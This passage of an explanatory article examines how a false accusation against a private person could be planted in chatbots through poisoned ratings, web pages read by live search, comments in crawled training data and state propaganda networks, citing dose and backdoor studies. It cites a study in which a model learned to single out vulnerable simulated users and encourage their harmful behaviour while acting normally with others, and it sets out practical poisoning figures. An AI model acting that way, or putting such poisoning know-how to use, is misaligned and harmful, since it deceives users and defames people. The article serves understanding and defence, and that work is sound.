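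They also varied the amount of poison, training 60 times for each headline at each setting. The revised paper gives 73% success with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, but the first version's wording suggests that the same 73% took 1,000 poisoned examples. The difference matters for judging the risk, because one person could plausibly submit 100 ratings in an afternoon, while 1,000 would take real persistence. If it took 1,000, the extra clean data did weaken the attack somewhat, since the first version gives 85% for 1,000 poisoned examples among only 2,000 clean ones.

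The clean data also did little to counteract the poisoned ratings. Zephyr-7B had already trained on UltraFeedback, and the researchers chose the dataset partly because it would barely change the model. Ratings on a live service would be far more numerous and would contain material the model hadn't seen, some of which might counteract the poisoned ratings. If a developer trained on a million ratings, 200 poisoned ones would make up 0.02% of them, compared with 10% in the main experiment. Research on pretraining has examined more closely whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more.

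### Answering an open question

The revised paper added a test in which the model answered questions such as "What is a wag?" in its own words.

GPT-4o gave each answer one score for repeating the planted claim and another for subtler signs of influence, such as unexplained suspicion. The final score was 70% of the first plus 30% of the second, and an answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or above. Subtle influence could contribute at most 0.3, so a poisoned answer had to contain some trace of the claim itself.

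With ordinary amounts of training data, the invented facts didn't appear. They reached 16% of answers only when the researchers used 10,000 training examples and poisoned 5,000 of them. The poster gives 11% for invented entities and 8% for false news, also with a large amount of data. If a false claim appeared in 16% of answers about Varnham, about one in six people who asked about her would read it, which would do her serious harm. But an attacker would have to supply half of a developer's ratings, which no ordinary user could do.

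The models in the two kinds of test were also trained differently. For the open questions, the researchers went through the data three times instead of once and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. They did this partly to stop the model from collapsing under KTO. The 65% and the 16% therefore come from different training runs, and the second run had 25 times as many poisoned examples.

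In the revised paper's abstract, the researchers write that the effects persist under DPO as well as KTO, and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on one formula. With DPO, the success rates were 11% and 5%, which they call comparable to KTO. That is fair for KTO's results on open questions, but it would be misleading next to the 65% and 80.7% from the multiple-choice tests. The DPO results are some evidence that the attack isn't peculiar to KTO, but they don't show that it works well.

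The attack did succeed with code, though not with facts. With 2,000 of the 5,000 examples poisoned, the model favoured a piece of insecure code 53% of the time, up from at most 3%. We can't infer much about the Varnham case from this, but it does suggest that rewarding a model's own answers can teach it quite specific things.

### From an invented animal to a real name

The study planted no claims about named people and did not involve any commercial developer's training system. According to the paper's appendix, a script assembled the training examples from prepared files and assigned the ratings, so nobody rated responses in a working chatbot. As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of the attack and no published experiment that tries it on a named person. The researchers have contacted major developers and acknowledge that private filters may already block attacks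 like theirs.

The invented animal is probably a better guide to Varnham's case than the financial news, because a model has almost no information about either the animal or Varnham. Her obscurity could make the attack easier in one respect. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues' analysis, when people disagree about which of two answers is better, KTO shifts the model towards the majority's choice if it gives equal weight to both kinds of rating. Thousands of honest raters might outvote an attacker who targets a national politician, but so few people rate answers about Varnham that a single enemy could be the majority.

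DPO can give more protection if at least some people rate honestly, because the model's starting point, called the reference model, has more influence on the result. Suppose 60% of the ratings prefer the accusation and β is 0.1. The analysis by Ethayarajh and colleagues implies that a fully trained model would still be more likely to give the honest answer if the reference model had favoured it by more than about 58 to one. With no honest ratings, that protection disappears.

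KTO also has a built-in tolerance for bad ratings, but it wouldn't help her much. The method gives little weight to an upvoted answer if training has already made it far less likely than it was in the reference model, because someone may have clicked the wrong button. An accusation that the model has just written half the time starts out as likely as it was in the reference model, so KTO gives its upvotes full weight.

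A model may also apply what it learns from ratings only in conversations like those that were rated. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train a model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with everyone else. The experiments did not involve an attacker, though the researchers mention malicious ratings as one way that feedback can go wrong.

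This result shows that a small minority of ratings can have a large effect, which is bad for Varnham. But a chatbot that accuses her only when asked to choose between two statements won't hurt her much, because strangers don't ask that. The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended results in the study by Hilel and colleagues fits this pattern, although the difference in training makes it hard to be sure.

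A developer may not use ratings the way the experiments did, either. KTO and DPO train the chatbot directly on the rated text, including the accusation itself. OpenAI has described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one reward signal among several, so a single false sentence would affect the weights much less directly. Other training uses no ratings at all. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when automatic rules set the reward, as they can for a maths problem with a known answer, an attacker has no outside preferences to poison. Developers can't easily write such a rule for questions about a piano tuner, so they may still use ratings for those.

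The length of the campaign could matter too. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the developer repeatedly collected ratings on the latest model and retrained it, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Hilel and colleagues trained on a single batch of ratings. With more rounds, an attacker could build on earlier gains, since a model that has become more likely to make the accusation might produce it more often in the next round. But each round would also include other people's ratings and other training, which might undo those gains.

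## Planting a claim through web pages

The man with a grudge against Odile Varnham can plant a false claim about her without talking to a chatbot. He could publish a page that falsely says she was convicted of stealing from a children's hospice, or post the accusation as a comment under someone else's article. A stranger could see the claim within hours through live search, or get it from a model months later if a crawler copies the page and a developer trains the model on it.

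News reports often confuse planting a claim in a model's training data with planting it in the pages a model finds through live search. The best-known demonstrations all used live search, which is easy to manipulate. The most detailed evidence about planting claims in training data comes from a simulation.

### What live search will repeat

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), described spending 20 minutes on an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results all repeated the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it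 wasn't satire, and for a while they seemed to treat it more seriously.

Germain deliberately chose a subject nobody else had written about, hot-dog-eating journalists, so his page had no competition. Some chatbots search the web when a user asks for details they don't have, and experts told him that chatbots are easier to mislead in those cases. Landymore pointed out in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that the same trick could spread libel.

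Both journalists made clear that the trick worked through search. But the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, introduced Germain's test with the claim that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data. A day is far too short for a page to pass through training into a released model. Less than four hours after Schneier's post went up, an anonymous reader asked Grok about the championship and posted the answer in a comment. Grok answered that Germain had made it up, and listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered the stunt. If the reader copied the answer faithfully, live search had picked up the correction about as quickly as the false claim.

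An experiment by Reboot Online, a marketing agency, came closer to Varnham's situation. In *Negative GEO experiment*, Sissons describes how the agency invented a man called Fred Brazeal and checked that neither chatbots nor Google had any information about him. The agency then published false allegations about him, including unethical marketing and legal action, on a few established websites. A monitoring tool sent the same questions about him to 11 AI models several times a day.

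After several weeks, two of the 11 models began citing the sites. Perplexity consistently included the allegations in its description of Brazeal, with cautious phrases such as "is reported as". ChatGPT mentioned them too, but questioned the sites' credibility and noted that no mainstream outlet supported the claims. The other nine, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, never mentioned him. ChatGPT's caution would only partly protect Varnham, because a head teacher who reads that some unreliable websites accuse her of theft still learns of the accusation.

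Reboot Online sells "generative engine optimisation", which means getting clients into chatbots' answers, so it profits if companies believe that those answers can be influenced. Its write-up mentions that ChatGPT's "non-search responses" also cast doubt on the sources, which might suggest that the claims had reached the model's weights. However, Sissons doesn't explain how the agency confirmed that search was off, or whether the training data was recent enough to include the pages. An answer that assesses particular websites also looks as if the chatbot had just read them. The other nine models didn't mention the claims, but that isn't evidence about training either, since some may not have been retrained during the experiment.

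In a similar test with a disease instead of a person, researchers at Gothenburg University published fake papers about an invented eye condition called bixonimania. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot repeated the claims. It does not specify whether the chatbots found the papers by searching or learned about the disease in training.

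In the most widely reported case, in June 2026, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum where about 45,000 people try to feed absurd falsehoods to AI systems, had been pretending to mourn Vance. A site calling itself WKNA49 then ran a story about both deaths. The site looked enough like a local broadcaster's that the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* called it an official news channel.

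According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo's answer cited the WKNA49 story and an unrelated ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies. The search in the published screenshot was "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposed his death and used words that hardly any honest page about Trump would contain. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said its feature had been "deliberately tricked".

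Coverage of this case also did not clearly separate the two routes. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* blamed "poisoned training or input data", and *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) used a word that implies lasting damage to a model. But according to DuckDuckGo's help page, the feature scans the web for relevant pages, writes a short answer from them and links to one or two sources. A false page among the results is enough to explain what happened. None of these tests took the minimum steps needed to show that a claim had reached the weights, which are to ask the model with search switched off and compare its answer with that of a version trained before the page existed.

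### From a web page to a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, an early paper on the training route first posted in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two weak points in well-known sources of training data. The first is that some organisations publish a dataset as a list of web addresses instead of copies of the pages. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The second involves Wikipedia, which developers often download as periodic snapshots. An edit made just before a snapshot can remain in it even if volunteers undo the edit minutes later.

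These attacks showed that outsiders could reach training data, but they covered a small part of it. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, according to Graf and colleagues. It is also a poor place to plant a claim about Varnham, a small-town piano tuner, because it has no article about Varnham and volunteers would probably delete a new one. The earlier studies also did not track planted text through the filters that developers apply before training.

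Graf and colleagues did follow it for comments, which gave them their overall estimate of 0.13%. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, and found comments on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 pages from late 2025.

They then replaced the real comments on saved copies of web pages with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. Extraction software, which strips out menus and other clutter to leave the main text, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

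Filtering removed far more. Only 28.8% of the remaining pages passed a set of simple rules about things like length, repetition and blocked addresses. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that the page was in English, and 47.1% of the English pages passed a program that scores quality. Together:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

That is the 5.5% behind the overall figure of 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its detailed results support the lower figure.

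These filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. Some of these comments contained defamatory claims about public figures. The rewriting didn't significantly improve survival, so an attacker may gain little from polishing the wording. But this should hardly reassure Varnham, because it also means that no step in the process checked for accusations.

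### How many pages an attacker would need

If each attempt has probability *p* of being included in the training set, an attacker who wants *n* copies there needs *n*/*p* attempts on average. Graf and colleagues used a target of 250, the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger that produced gibberish. Planting a claim about a person might take more or fewer documents.

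| Pages the attacker tries | Chance that the comment gets into the training set | Pages needed for 250 copies, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random crawled pages | 0.13% | About 190,000 |
| Random crawled pages, posting only where no account is needed | 0.03% | About 820,000 |
| Only pages with comments | 4% | About 6,300 |

The first and last rows describe nearly the same amount of posting. Only 3.4% of random pages have comments, so someone who tries 190,000 pages can comment on about 6,300.

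The middle row is based on a separate breakdown by Graf and colleagues of 372,883 pages with comments. Of these, 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. This assumes that comments on these pages survive extraction and filtering as often as comments on other pages. They may survive less often, because open forms attract spam, which could lower a page's quality score.

All three figures are averages. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the number of copies would usually be between about 220 and 280, and an attacker would need about 11% more attempts to be 95% sure of reaching 250. But the attempts aren't independent, because one spam filter can remove thousands of similar comments.

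The language check also makes inclusion look less likely than it would be for someone posting in English, who would skip pages in other languages. If English pages passed the other filters at the measured rates, a comment on one would have nearly a 10% chance of inclusion.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages would be a larger share than Wikipedia has in Dolma 3. That comparison holds only if the attacker comments on every page in the crawl that has comments. One man leaving 6,300 comments would reach a far smaller share, but that many comments about Varnham, an unknown piano tuner, would still be conspicuous. People who know Varnham would probably find some of them long before a model learned anything from them.

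He might publish his own page instead. The figures for comments don't apply there, because the filters would run on his page rather than on a newspaper article or blog post with his comment underneath.

### Rewritten text and advertisements

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This removes some kinds of planted material much more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, a paragraph at a time. Strings of random characters survived on about 1% of pages, and the triggers for one type of backdoor on 6.7%. But plainly worded claims that one company or product was better than another survived on 65.3%.

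A sentence accusing Varnham of theft is much more like those claims than like random characters. If a developer trained only on rewritten text and her accuser's comments survived at the same rate, the accuser would need about 285,000 random pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 copies. Rewriting could even help him by turning an angry comment into neutral, encyclopedic prose.

Advertisements turned out not to work for planting claims, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites without asking each owner. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before the browser runs the code that fetches the advertisements.

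The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs this code. Three-quarters of the slots now filled with content in a separate frame, which browsers seal off from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's list of suggested topics or stray computer code. Advertising networks isolate advertisements for other reasons, but the isolation also keeps their text out of training data.

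### What the simulation leaves out

Graf and colleagues tested automated comments on private copies of WordPress rather than on real websites, because posting there could have harmed the sites and their readers. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in their breakdown. The copies used default settings that allowed anonymous posting, and the comments went through and appeared in the extracted text. Public sites often have defences that these copies lacked, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect protections that run on a site's server.

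The 71.9% also doesn't account for moderation, because the simulation replaced comments that a site had already published with planted ones. A newspaper that checks comments before publication might reject an accusation of theft against a named private person. The 0.13% is therefore better read as the odds for a published comment than for a submitted one.

Commercial developers may also crawl different pages than Common Crawl does, or visit the same pages more or less often, so a planted claim's odds of reaching their training sets could be higher or lower.

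### State campaigns and the dispute over "grooming"

Governments can publish far more than any private enemy can. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. At the time it had more than 190 sites, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI models rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

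NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact about a third of the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as an attack on training. However, *AI and Data Voids* (2025), by NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, reported that the chatbots often cited Pravda articles directly, which suggests they found them through live search. People use "grooming" for both routes, which adds to the confusion.

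In one of Sadeghi's examples, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had been killed in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military replied that several of its employees had that name, but that none was an F-16 instructor or had any connection with the story. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the claim anyway. Before the strike, the name had been linked online only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so almost no other information competed with the false story. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void, and Varnham's name is also one.

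Sadeghi also quotes John Mark Dougan, whom she describes as a Kremlin propagandist, telling a Moscow audience that spreading Russian narratives can "change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence of intent, but not of success. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the issue, since it sells AI companies a product for blocking such claims.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, questioned the grooming explanation. They ran what they describe as a preliminary audit from Manchester and Bern, giving four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives, and found that the chatbots very rarely repeated those narratives. They suggest chatbots may cite Kremlin-linked sites because they find no better sources. A writer at the University of Technology Sydney tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots dismissed the claims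 as false, according to UTS (2025).

Later studies examined more answers or chose harder questions. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies studied 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election (*LLM grooming, measured*, 2026). GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian front organisation (reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження*, 2026).

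| Study | What the researchers asked about | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, described by Sadeghi | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Chatbots repeated them as fact in about 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, figures from UTS | Kremlin-linked narratives | 5% of answers repeated disinformation; 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian |
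| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Both models repeated them in about 70% of answers |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one Russian front organisation | About one in six answers supported or amplified them; 52% refuted them |

The percentages differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. GDI looked for data voids, where a chatbot has little else to read, while many questions about an election have well-documented answers. A chatbot can also repeat a claim without endorsing it. In GDI's test, Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, compared with 20% for Mistral. The phrasing of a question also affects the results. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbots' answers, and more often when the question was biased.

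The Latvian study is the strongest evidence that the Pravda network matters less than its reputation suggests. The network accounted for only 1% of citations of hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure didn't rise before the election, and Russian-language answers about Sweden's election showed a similar problem. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how AI assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign.

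However, citations show only what a chatbot found while answering. A model that learned a false story in pretraining could repeat it without citing anything, and counting links would miss it. The study therefore weakens the case that grooming happens through search, but it doesn't settle whether any of the network's 3.6 million articles changed a model's weights.

The developers of the open model TildeOpen took that possibility seriously enough to remove the Pravda network's domains from their training data, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. If they are right, earlier models may well have trained on some of the articles. But a model doesn't necessarily learn anything from a page in its training set, and Sadeghi notes that the network mostly republishes stories from state media and other outlets. Even if a model had learned one of those stories, it would be hard to tell which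 copy it had learned from.

Leaked documents attributed to Russia's Social Design Agency describe another attempt. Bloomberg, quoted in beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, reports that 73 leaked files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. According to a document cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites*, about 200,000 web pages were created for a project targeting Germany, and the plan was to "train" six AI platforms a month.

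An earlier account of the leak, osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, was more cautious. It describes servers that were already running and websites still in preparation, for a database of more than 200,000 pages. Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, assumed that the leak was genuine. A genuine leak is good evidence of what the agency planned, but people can exaggerate their achievements in project plans. The leak also doesn't show that any developer collected the pages.

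Russia isn't the only country involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days to try to make chatbots argue for Israel. The column also warns that material a chatbot takes from the web becomes part of its training data, where its sources are lost. This is possible, but the column gives no evidence that it happened with this site.

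### Defences at the search engine and the crawler

In May 2026, Google updated its spam policy to mention attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search results. Google called the change a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Sites that break the rules can rank lower or disappear from results, as Gizmodo's *Google's spam policies now apply to attempts to manipulate AI* explains. This gives Google a clear basis for acting against networks of fake sites. The policy may be less effective against a single page that falsely accuses Varnham of theft, because that page might not look like spam.

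Blocking known propaganda sites can keep them out of a chatbot's search results without necessarily stopping it from repeating their claims. When GDI blocked 191 such sites for Claude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. In May 2025, NewsGuard similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites.

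Blocklists also miss many propaganda pages. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that did, because many were on mainstream sites. Using language models to classify the pages by their content worked better. The best model scored 0.73, where 1 means finding every such page with no false alarms. Smaller models often misclassified pages about a narrative as endorsing it.

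That mistake would matter for Varnham. If a local newspaper reported that someone was spreading a false story about her and the hospice, its article would contain nearly the same words as the accusation, so a crude filter could remove the correction along with the lie. Her accuser's new blog would not be on any list of propaganda sites.

For the training route, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the rest of a page, either removing them or filtering them more strictly. Removing them would close this route almost completely but would also discard much useful discussion. Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and check those with new comments more closely. This could catch a sudden burst of accusations under old articles, though it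 would flag many ordinary conversations too.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating repetitive comments. Because WordPress is so common, a change in its default settings could protect a large share of the sites at risk. Graf and colleagues worry most about languages with little text online, where a modest number of planted comments makes up a larger share of the text a model is trained on. Varnham has the same problem in any language, since only three honest pages mention her. If her accuser publishes on his own domain, these protections for comments won't apply.

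## How many false examples it takes

The estimate that Odile Varnham's enemy would have to post about 6,300 comments assumes that 250 copies of his accusation in a training set are enough. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, which did not test a claim about a person. Researchers who planted opinions or false facts have used from 26 examples to tens of millions of words. The effects ranged from a slight preference for one car maker to a firm belief in something untrue.

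### Dose and poisoning rate

The dose is the number of training examples that carry a planted claim, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training data that they make up. Researchers usually measure pretraining data in tokens, so

poisoning rate = (poisoned documents × average tokens per document) / total training tokens

The 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes 420,000 tokens in all. The smallest model normally trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion:

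420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The number of poisoned documents is the same in both cases, but their share of the training data is about 22 times lower for the largest model. If the attack needed a share of 0.0035% to work, the attacker would have to supply about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model and about 210,000 to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. One person couldn't easily manage that. If the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, 250 are enough in every case, and a larger crawl is even more likely to include them.

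Measuring the dose by number of documents can be misleading because documents vary widely in length. The short comments that Graf and colleagues planted are roughly 50 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

### What 250 documents taught

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

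The researchers then gave the models ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of their continuations. Perplexity indicates how hard a text is to predict, so gibberish scores very high. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

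Larger models usually train on more text, which should dilute the false examples, but they may also need fewer examples to learn something, so the two effects could have cancelled out. To check, the researchers also trained models with 600 million and 2 billion weights on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, so extra clean text did little to protect models of a given size.

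The researchers saw the same pattern when they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another test, they fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests after a trigger. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate.

Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study didn't test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German.

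Clean text probably offered so little protection because it never contained the trigger. Even billions of tokens of it couldn't teach the model to write something else after the trigger. By contrast, when a false claim is about a well-known person, plenty of other text also affects what the model writes after that person's name.

### Attacks on names

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried to change how models handle particular names. They fine-tuned models with up to 11 billion weights on tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. To the training data they added 100 mislabelled texts that mentioned James Bond, with hostile texts labelled as positive. Afterwards, a model misjudged 92.8% of hostile texts that mentioned James Bond, even in datasets the researchers hadn't poisoned.

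Correctly labelled examples would be harder for a human checker to spot. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of them, chosen because the model found them difficult, and 77.6% with 400.

The paper's abstract uses Joe Biden as an example, but the experiments targeted the phrase "James Bond" and a few others, such as "Apple iPhone". Whenever the chosen phrase appeared, the models misjudged the tone of the text or, in a second attack, produced broken output, but they didn't learn any false facts.

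The 100 poisoned examples made up 2% of a training set of only about 5,000, and training went through the set ten times. After two passes the error rate was only 21.4%, so repetition can matter as much as the number of different examples.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, came closer to an attack on someone's reputation. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a small open chatbot, on 52,000 questions and answers. Some of the questions were about Biden, and they paired these with subtly negative answers about him. ChatGPT then rated the tone of the model's answers to 200 new questions. Without slanted examples, none of the answers were negative. With 26 slanted examples, 26% were negative, with 52, 40% were, and with 520, 44.5% were.

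Adding more poisoned examples didn't raise the share of negative answers about Biden any further, partly because some questions, such as which president he served under, can't be answered negatively. Even a stronger model that the researchers explicitly told to be negative gave negative answers only 44% of the time. The attack had little effect on answers about other politicians. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose by 1.5 percentage points and those about Donald Trump by 0.5.

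To supply complete questions and answers, an attacker would have to work for the developer as a data annotator or publish a dataset that the developer adopts. The answers were also slanted rather than specifically false. Getting a model to emphasize criticism of a president's policies is probably easier than getting it to state a made-up criminal conviction.

### Competing text about the same person

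An additional experiment by Yan and colleagues is the best evidence on what happens when a model is trained on both honest and poisoned text about the same person. They kept the slanted examples about Biden at 0.5% of the training set, or about 260 examples, and mixed in ordinary examples about him.

| Ordinary examples about Biden | Negative answers, measured | Negative answers, predicted by share |
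|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The predictions come from a simple rule that isn't in the paper. If *F* is the number of slanted examples about Biden and *T* the number of ordinary ones, then

predicted share of negative answers = 44.5% × F / (F + T)

The rule fits surprisingly well for such a crude one, although the evidence is a single set of results for one model and one person. The ordinary examples worked because they were about Biden, and so lowered the share of text about him that was slanted. They never made up more than 1% of the training set, so they can't have worked by diluting it as a whole.

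The same rule suggests that an attacker needs more false examples as the training set grows only if the competing text grows too. A made-up trigger has no competing text, so *T* is zero and the planted share stays at 100% however large the training set gets. Honest text about a national politician grows with the size of the crawl, so an attacker has to supply more false text to keep up. In that case, the poisoning rate is a better guide to the difficulty than the number of false examples.

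*Layer of Truth*, a paper from October 2025, describes experiments that vary the share of false examples in the training data. Models are trained further on true and false versions of the same facts, with false versions making up from 10% to 100% of the mix.

Yan and colleagues found another possible sign of competition when they tried the same attack on two subjects. It raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but about abortion only from 10% to 32%. They suggest that the pretraining data contained far more about abortion, which made the model's existing attitudes harder to override. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two subjects differ in other ways.

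A large share isn't enough on its own. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents failed even though they contained all the text about the trigger that the model ever saw. An attacker needs enough examples for the model to learn from them at all, and then enough to outweigh whatever else it has learned about the person.

### Opinions and falsehoods planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. For the belief experiment, they wrote conversations supporting 50 product preferences and 50 false comparisons. A few of the comparisons were about historical people, including claims that Napoleon was older than Julius Caesar and that Richard Feynman's discoveries came before Isaac Newton's.

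After the models had been through fine-tuning and preference tuning, the researchers asked them new questions about the same pairs and checked which of two prewritten answers each model gave a higher probability. The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. In one example, the largest model also generated its own answer, which falsely stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

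The rate of 0.1% covers all 100 claims together. If the researchers divided the poisoned text evenly, each claim received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. They tested lower overall rates only for the attack that makes models produce gibberish, which still worked at 0.001%, so the study doesn't show how little text it takes to plant a belief. The gibberish result also doesn't predict how well other behaviours survive later training, since a trigger meant to make models obey harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after that training.

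Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested false statements rather than preferences. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors but scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the false text made up a million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 medical articles, and harmful content rose by a modest 4.8%. But a million tokens is a small amount of text, equal to the average for each claim in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The hundredfold difference between the two papers' headline rates is therefore little evidence of which attack needed more text per claim. The medical articles covered a whole subject rather than one claim, so each falsehood probably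 received less than a million tokens.

Researchers at NYU Langone simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset, although the hospital's summary could give the impression that they poisoned GPT-4. Medical misinformation differs from an accusation against Varnham because thousands of honest articles discuss vaccines or surgery, while almost none discuss her.

### What remained after fine-tuning

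Graf and colleagues give the clearest figures on how much of a planted preference survives. For each pair of rival companies, such as Citroen and Renault, they wrote 60 questions and answers favouring one of the two, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often a model gives a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%.

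At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the score of the largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights, rose 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. The model still favoured the other company more than a quarter of the time. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model scored 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean one, a difference of 2.6 points (the scores are rounded).

The researchers gave each model about 40 training tokens per weight, so the same rate gives a larger model a much larger dose. This makes it possible to compare models that received nearly the same dose at very different rates.

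| Model size, in weights | Poisoning rate | Approximate dose, in tokens | Rise after pretraining | Rise left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
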